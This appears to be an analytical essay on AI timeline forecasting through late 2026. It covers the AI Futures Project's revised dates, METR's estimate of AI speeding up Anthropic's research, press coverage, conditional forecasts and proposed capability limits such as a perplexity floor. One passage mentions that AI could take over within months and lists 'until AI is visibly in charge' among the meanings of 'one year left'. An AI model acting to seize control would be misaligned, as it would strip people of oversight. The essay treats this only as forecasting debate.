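| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every mental task (the group's definition of AGI) |
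| Superintelligence | AI vastly more capable than people |

The next table gives the medians of Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland. The April 2026 figures marked "about" come from the group's statement that those dates had moved earlier by roughly a year and a half.

| Milestone | Published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-expert-dominating AI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
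| Top-expert-dominating AI | January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| Automated coder | January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Automated coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Automated coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo's median was bound to move somewhat later, because nine months had passed without the event. But if his uncertainty was like that in the lognormal example, the passage of time alone would have moved it by less than two months. It moved by about two and a half years, so most of the change must have come from new evidence and the group's new forecasting model.

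*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. The best score on one coding test had reached 74.5% by mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the move from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario placed within 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo had enough new data to raise their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

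The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% average mostly reflected things like test scores and data-centre construction, and that AI was speeding up AI research by only 17% of the amount predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied that the revenue of the leading AI companies had since exceeded their prediction. Revenue is better evidence that customers find AI useful than test scores are, but it does not show that AI can do research.

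By April the dates were moving earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI agents had improved at coding faster than they expected. They now estimated that the length of coding task AI could handle was doubling every four to four and a half months, rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by a new model that he lowered his bar for automated coding from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year. This second change was a judgement about what the milestone requires, and could not have been derived from the trend.

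The largest revision came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines of the group, had given the superhuman researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

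Their main evidence was an investigation of the AI company Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the revision, says METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, this implies that AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put the real speed-up five months ahead of the scenario, although AI's contribution to research had previously been one of the measures on which events lagged furthest behind it.

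A single estimate and a guess are weak evidence for moving a date so far. METR's figure of 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, and at 1.1 there would be almost no speed-up. METR also removed from the public version its evidence that growth in computing power could not account for the change. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that dates should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting, and thought that many of those now changing their dates should have done so months earlier.

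### How the press reported the changes

The forecasts that moved to later dates were about what AI would be able to do, but in January 2026 newspapers reported the change as a postponement of the end of the world. The *Guardian* story, which the *Irish Examiner* republished as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described him as rethinking "the Timeline for Humanity's End". The *Daily Mirror* promised readers that an expert would reveal "exactly how long is left".

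The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* contrasted 2027 with a new date of 2034 for superintelligence. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that 2027 was a modal (single most likely) year, while 2034 came from a model run on median settings. Those settings were Lifland's, although several newspapers presented the result as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's own median for top-expert-dominating AI moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half, rather than the seven years between 2027 and 2034.

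The forecasters are partly to blame. They admitted in January that they had not reported their old medians or new modal year very prominently, which made the figures hard for journalists to find and compare.

The Chinese article on the November revision was more careful. Its headline said only that a superhuman AI researcher might arrive next year, and the text warned that METR's 80% was a guess. One good article does not show that the press reports earlier dates better than later ones. The forecasters were less careful in the subtitle of their own post, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". It gives a year without a probability, which is how the original misunderstanding began.

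### Who has forecast AI progress well

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with what different groups had expected. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, as things they expected in six months took between six and 18 months.

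Most forecasters had expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of the year, but they had reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, which many people had considered extreme, projected that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

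These results count against dismissing short timelines as hype, but they are much closer to one observation than to dozens, because the same unexpected acceleration affected almost all the forecasts. A forecaster who always predicts rapid progress will look accurate only when progress is fast. Results for 2025 alone were more mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo had been too optimistic about one coding test, and so were the forecasters in a survey they cite, who expected a score of 88% when the actual score was 81%. But the same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

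Accurate forecasts of test scores also do not guarantee an accurate forecast of when human-level AI will arrive. The research group Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores. But it points out that someone can expect rapid gains on tests and still think human-level AI is far off, if they think the tests measure little of what it would need.

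OpenAI's dates are goals, which makes them harder to score as forecasts. A company can set a goal that it thinks it will probably miss, and in this case OpenAI also decides whether it has succeeded. Sam Altman set an internal target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to TechCentral.ie. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met an earlier goal, an "automated research intern". An "automated AI researcher" need not meet the AI Futures Project's definition of a superhuman one, so OpenAI could meet its target in one year and the group's forecast could come true in another.

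### Whether to publish a date

The simplest argument for publishing is honesty. If forecasters expect AI to overtake human researchers within two years and say nothing, everyone else is left to plan for a future the forecasters do not expect. But honesty also requires considering what readers will understand, and putting the single most likely year in a title gave many readers a false idea of what its authors believed.

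Critics say that a date is more precise than anyone's knowledge allows. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that people who put a probability on catastrophe are "just giving you their gut feeling" (quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). He was not talking about dates, and he had himself given a probability of 10 to 20%. But AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) accepts that the group's forecasts also rely heavily on intuition. Keeping quiet does not avoid the guesswork, because a government that makes no preparations is also relying on a guess about timing. The published ranges may also be too narrow, which is more worrying. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's figures implied by November.

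A second argument is that early warning gives people time to prepare. There is little evidence for this so far among the general public, since Menon and Zhang found that nearer dates did not increase support for policy. A date may matter more if it reaches a senior official. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), although that does not show he acted on it. Officials who do act could also use a short timeline to justify racing, as described earlier.

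Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it would be too slow for AGI arriving in 2027, or if it would fail were AGI to arrive later. If that is right, people who are preparing need to know the earliest and latest plausible dates more than the most likely one. For example, a ministry that hires staff on short contracts because it expects AGI in 2027 could be short of staff in 2029 if AGI still hasn't arrived.

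Kokotajlo and colleagues argued that being specific would let people "evaluate years later who was right". That is possible for forecasts of revenue and test scores, but harder for forecasts of an automated coder or a superhuman AI researcher, because both are defined by what a company would choose if it had to give up either its people or its AI. No company is likely to face that choice, so even after a milestone has been reached, forecasters will have to estimate when it happened.

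Forecasts by companies can be even harder to check. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* complains that Anthropic's intended probability is unclear, with some of its statements suggesting more than 50%. The writer expected the prediction to be clearly false by mid-2027, but warned that checking it could take longer if Anthropic kept its most powerful systems to itself.

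That secrecy is also a reason for outsiders to publish. Staff at AI companies see new systems months before the public does, and an independent forecast gives governments something to compare with what the companies tell them. But the outsiders get much of their evidence from the same companies. The AI Futures Project has used surveys of Anthropic's employees, who may overestimate how much AI helps them, and its November forecast relied on a report that only METR and Anthropic have seen in full.

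Gary Marcus objects more strongly in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, calling such forecasts "practically marketing materials" for companies that want investors to believe AGI is imminent. But when *AI 2027* came out, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already predicted AGI within five years, so investors did not need the scenario to hear that claim. Endorsement from independent critics of the industry could still have made the claim more convincing, but nobody seems to have measured whether it did.

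Marcus also describes a loss of trust, saying that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry after Kokotajlo moved his date to around 2030 and felt he had been "sold a bill of goods". Krishnan already opposed the idea of imminent AGI, as his reaction to GPT-5 had shown, so this is weak evidence that the revision changed anyone's mind. The earlier updating example suggests that people should lose little trust if they heard 2027 as one possibility among several, and a lot if they heard it as a promise.

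People who reject a forecast also risk their credibility. Marcus wrote that AGI was "NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term", which ends in January 2029. He gave no probability either. He also said that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI would probably not arrive this decade. That is only narrowly true, because Kokotajlo's median of around 2030 implies a slightly less than even chance of AGI before then.

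### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Publishing a forecast about AI can change what AI companies and governments do, and so make the forecast less accurate. Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows development, and a 10% chance if someone does. If the chance of a slowdown is 10%, the overall forecast is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10%, or 55%. If publishing that forecast alarms people and raises the chance of a slowdown to 30%, the overall chance falls to 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. The published figure is then 10 percentage points too high, even though it was correct when it was written.

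In principle, the forecaster could look for a number that stays accurate after publication. If the extra chance of a slowdown is proportional to the published figure, that number is about 47%. Publishing it would raise the chance of a slowdown to about 27%, which would make the overall chance about 47%, as published. But nobody can predict governments' reactions well enough to do this.

A conditional forecast, which assumes that nobody slows development, avoids this problem. If the chance of reaching the milestone under that assumption is 60%, it stays 60% however many people read the forecast and call for a pause. The AI Futures Project adopted this approach in August 2026, after realising that its members had not agreed on what they were forecasting. Some had assumed there would be no deliberate slowdown, while the group's published documents implied that the dates allowed for one. All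 its dates now assume that AI advances as fast as technically feasible.

However, a successful warning makes the forecast impossible to test. If governments agree to a pause in 2027 and no superhuman AI researcher appears, the forecasters can say that their forecast assumed no pause, and their critics can say that nothing was going to happen anyway. This is another case of the prevention paradox. As with the Ebola projections, headlines can easily leave out that assumption.

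Forecasts can also bring an event closer. If a short timeline persuades investors to pay for more chips and researchers, development may speed up. This can happen even if the forecast already assumes the fastest feasible pace, because extra money changes what is feasible. A goal such as OpenAI's is intended to speed up development, by directing staff and computing power towards meeting the date.

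The AI Futures Project wants to prevent the outcome it forecasts. In July 2026 it proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research and making AI companies more open, and in November it called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If these efforts succeed, 2027 will pass without the events it forecast, and someone will count the forecast as a failed prediction.

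### Six ways to say "we have one year left"

The slogan leaves out what happens when the year is up. Mowshowitz lists several possible meanings, including the time until AI reaches some level of ability, until people can no longer change the outcome, until AI is visibly in charge, and until everyone is dead. He reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could possibly take over within six to 12 months. The AI Futures Project's forecast is about research in 2027, but a listener could easily take both claims as "one year left".

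Suppose that in early December 2026 a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive within a year if nobody slows development. If the curve has the same shape as in the lognormal example, the chance is 10% by mid-April 2027 and 90% by September 2029. The forecaster could express this forecast in at least six ways.

| Form | "We have one year left", rewritten | What it commits the speaker to |
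|---|---|---|
| Headline year | "AI will replace human AI researchers in 2027." | The event happening by 31 December 2027 |
| Countdown | "AI will replace human AI researchers in one year." | The event happening by early December 2027, with the number falling steadily until then |
| Full distribution | "There is a 10% chance by mid-April 2027, 50% by early December 2027 and 90% by September 2029." | Probabilities that people can check properly only over many forecasts |
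| Conditional statement | "If nobody slows AI development, there is an even chance by early December 2027." | Nothing, if there is a slowdown |
| Observable milestones | "If Anthropic's models are still improving at their present rate in June, I will keep my date. If they have returned to the old rate, I will move it later." | Changing the forecast in a direction named in advance |
| Regular update | "My median is early December 2027. I will publish a new one every three months, next to the old ones." | Publishing revisions even when they are embarrassing |

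The headline year makes a 53% chance look certain. One reason for using it is the hope that a nearer year will increase support for policy. Researchers have tested whether it does, and Menon and Zhang's results do not show that it does.

Tetik and Faro showed that stating the time left makes a threat feel nearer. The advice to use a countdown to create urgency is therefore **tested**, but only for threats presented as certain and for people who saw the wording once. Repeating the countdown would be awkward for this forecaster, whose median wait would be about nine months in both June and December 2027 if nothing had happened. Listeners who had heard "one year" would expect six months in June and zero in December. The advice to avoid repeating a countdown is **inferred** from this arithmetic, because nobody has tested how people react.

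The advice to give probabilities has been **tested** for weather warnings, where they improved trust and decisions, and the vaccine and volcano experiments support giving a range. Applying this advice to AI dates is **inferred**. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's 10% and 90% dates for an automated coder were January 2027 and April 2030, while Lifland's were June 2027 and October 2070. A headline with only their medians would have hidden that they nearly agreed on how soon it could happen but differed by about 40 years on how long it might take.

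Putting the condition in the same sentence as the date might make it harder for a journalist to drop, but that advice is **inferred**.

The case for naming milestones is also **inferred**. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters questions of this kind, such as how likely AI progress would be to more than triple in speed if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. The survey shows specialists can answer such questions, but it did not test whether the answers help the public. For Anthropic's models, the relevant rates on METR's combined score are about 29 points a year since October 2025 and 15 before that, so a forecaster could say in advance what each rate would mean.

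Regular updates are the format the AI Futures Project has tried hardest to keep to, and the case for them is also **inferred**. They make it normal for a date to move earlier or later, which should make any one change look less like a retreat. They also give newspapers several chances a year to report a new date for doomsday. The schedule is harder to keep than it sounds, since the group published its second-quarter update in mid-August after spending the time on other projects.

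A forecaster can combine these forms by saying, "If nobody slows development, there is about an even chance that AI will be able to replace human AI researchers within a year, but it could take until 2029 or later." That is too long for a placard, but short enough to say in an interview and to be quoted in full. It is unknown whether it would worry people as much as "one year left."

### Limits on ability instead of dates

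A rule can also take effect when AI reaches a measured level of ability, whatever the date. On 23 November 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki had proposed shared limits of this kind. A week later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called on AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before each further step (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

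The limits could rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). A model that always gives the word that actually comes next a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one in two lowers the perplexity to 2. In general, perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each word that came next. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so companies would agree not to go below a set perplexity until they had shown that their safeguards were good enough.

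A limit tied to perplexity does not need a forecast. If progress is twice as fast as expected, the limit takes effect sooner, and if progress stalls, there is no missed date to discredit the people who proposed it. Nobody knows at what perplexity AI becomes dangerous, but companies that agreed on a number would all know when the limit applied, and that kind of certainty made cooperation easier in the threshold games. The proposal does not yet have a penalty or an agreed inspector.

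But perplexity measures only part of a model's capability. Companies also improve their models with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. A company could therefore make its models much better at writing software or doing research while keeping their perplexity above the floor.

This objection is stronger against relying on perplexity alone than against capability limits in general. Companies could combine several measures, including tests of what a model can do after all its training, though that would create more to argue about. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in which measure the industry adopts. It said the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve, which is sensible if outsiders judge the improvement. If the companies judge it themselves, they could keep raising the limit to stay just above their latest model.

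A capability limit would not get rid of countdowns either. Suppose companies agreed to stop when their models had gained another 29 points on the score METR used at Anthropic. They would reach the limit in a year at the recent rate, and in almost two at the earlier rate. Somebody would use the recent rate to announce that one year was left.
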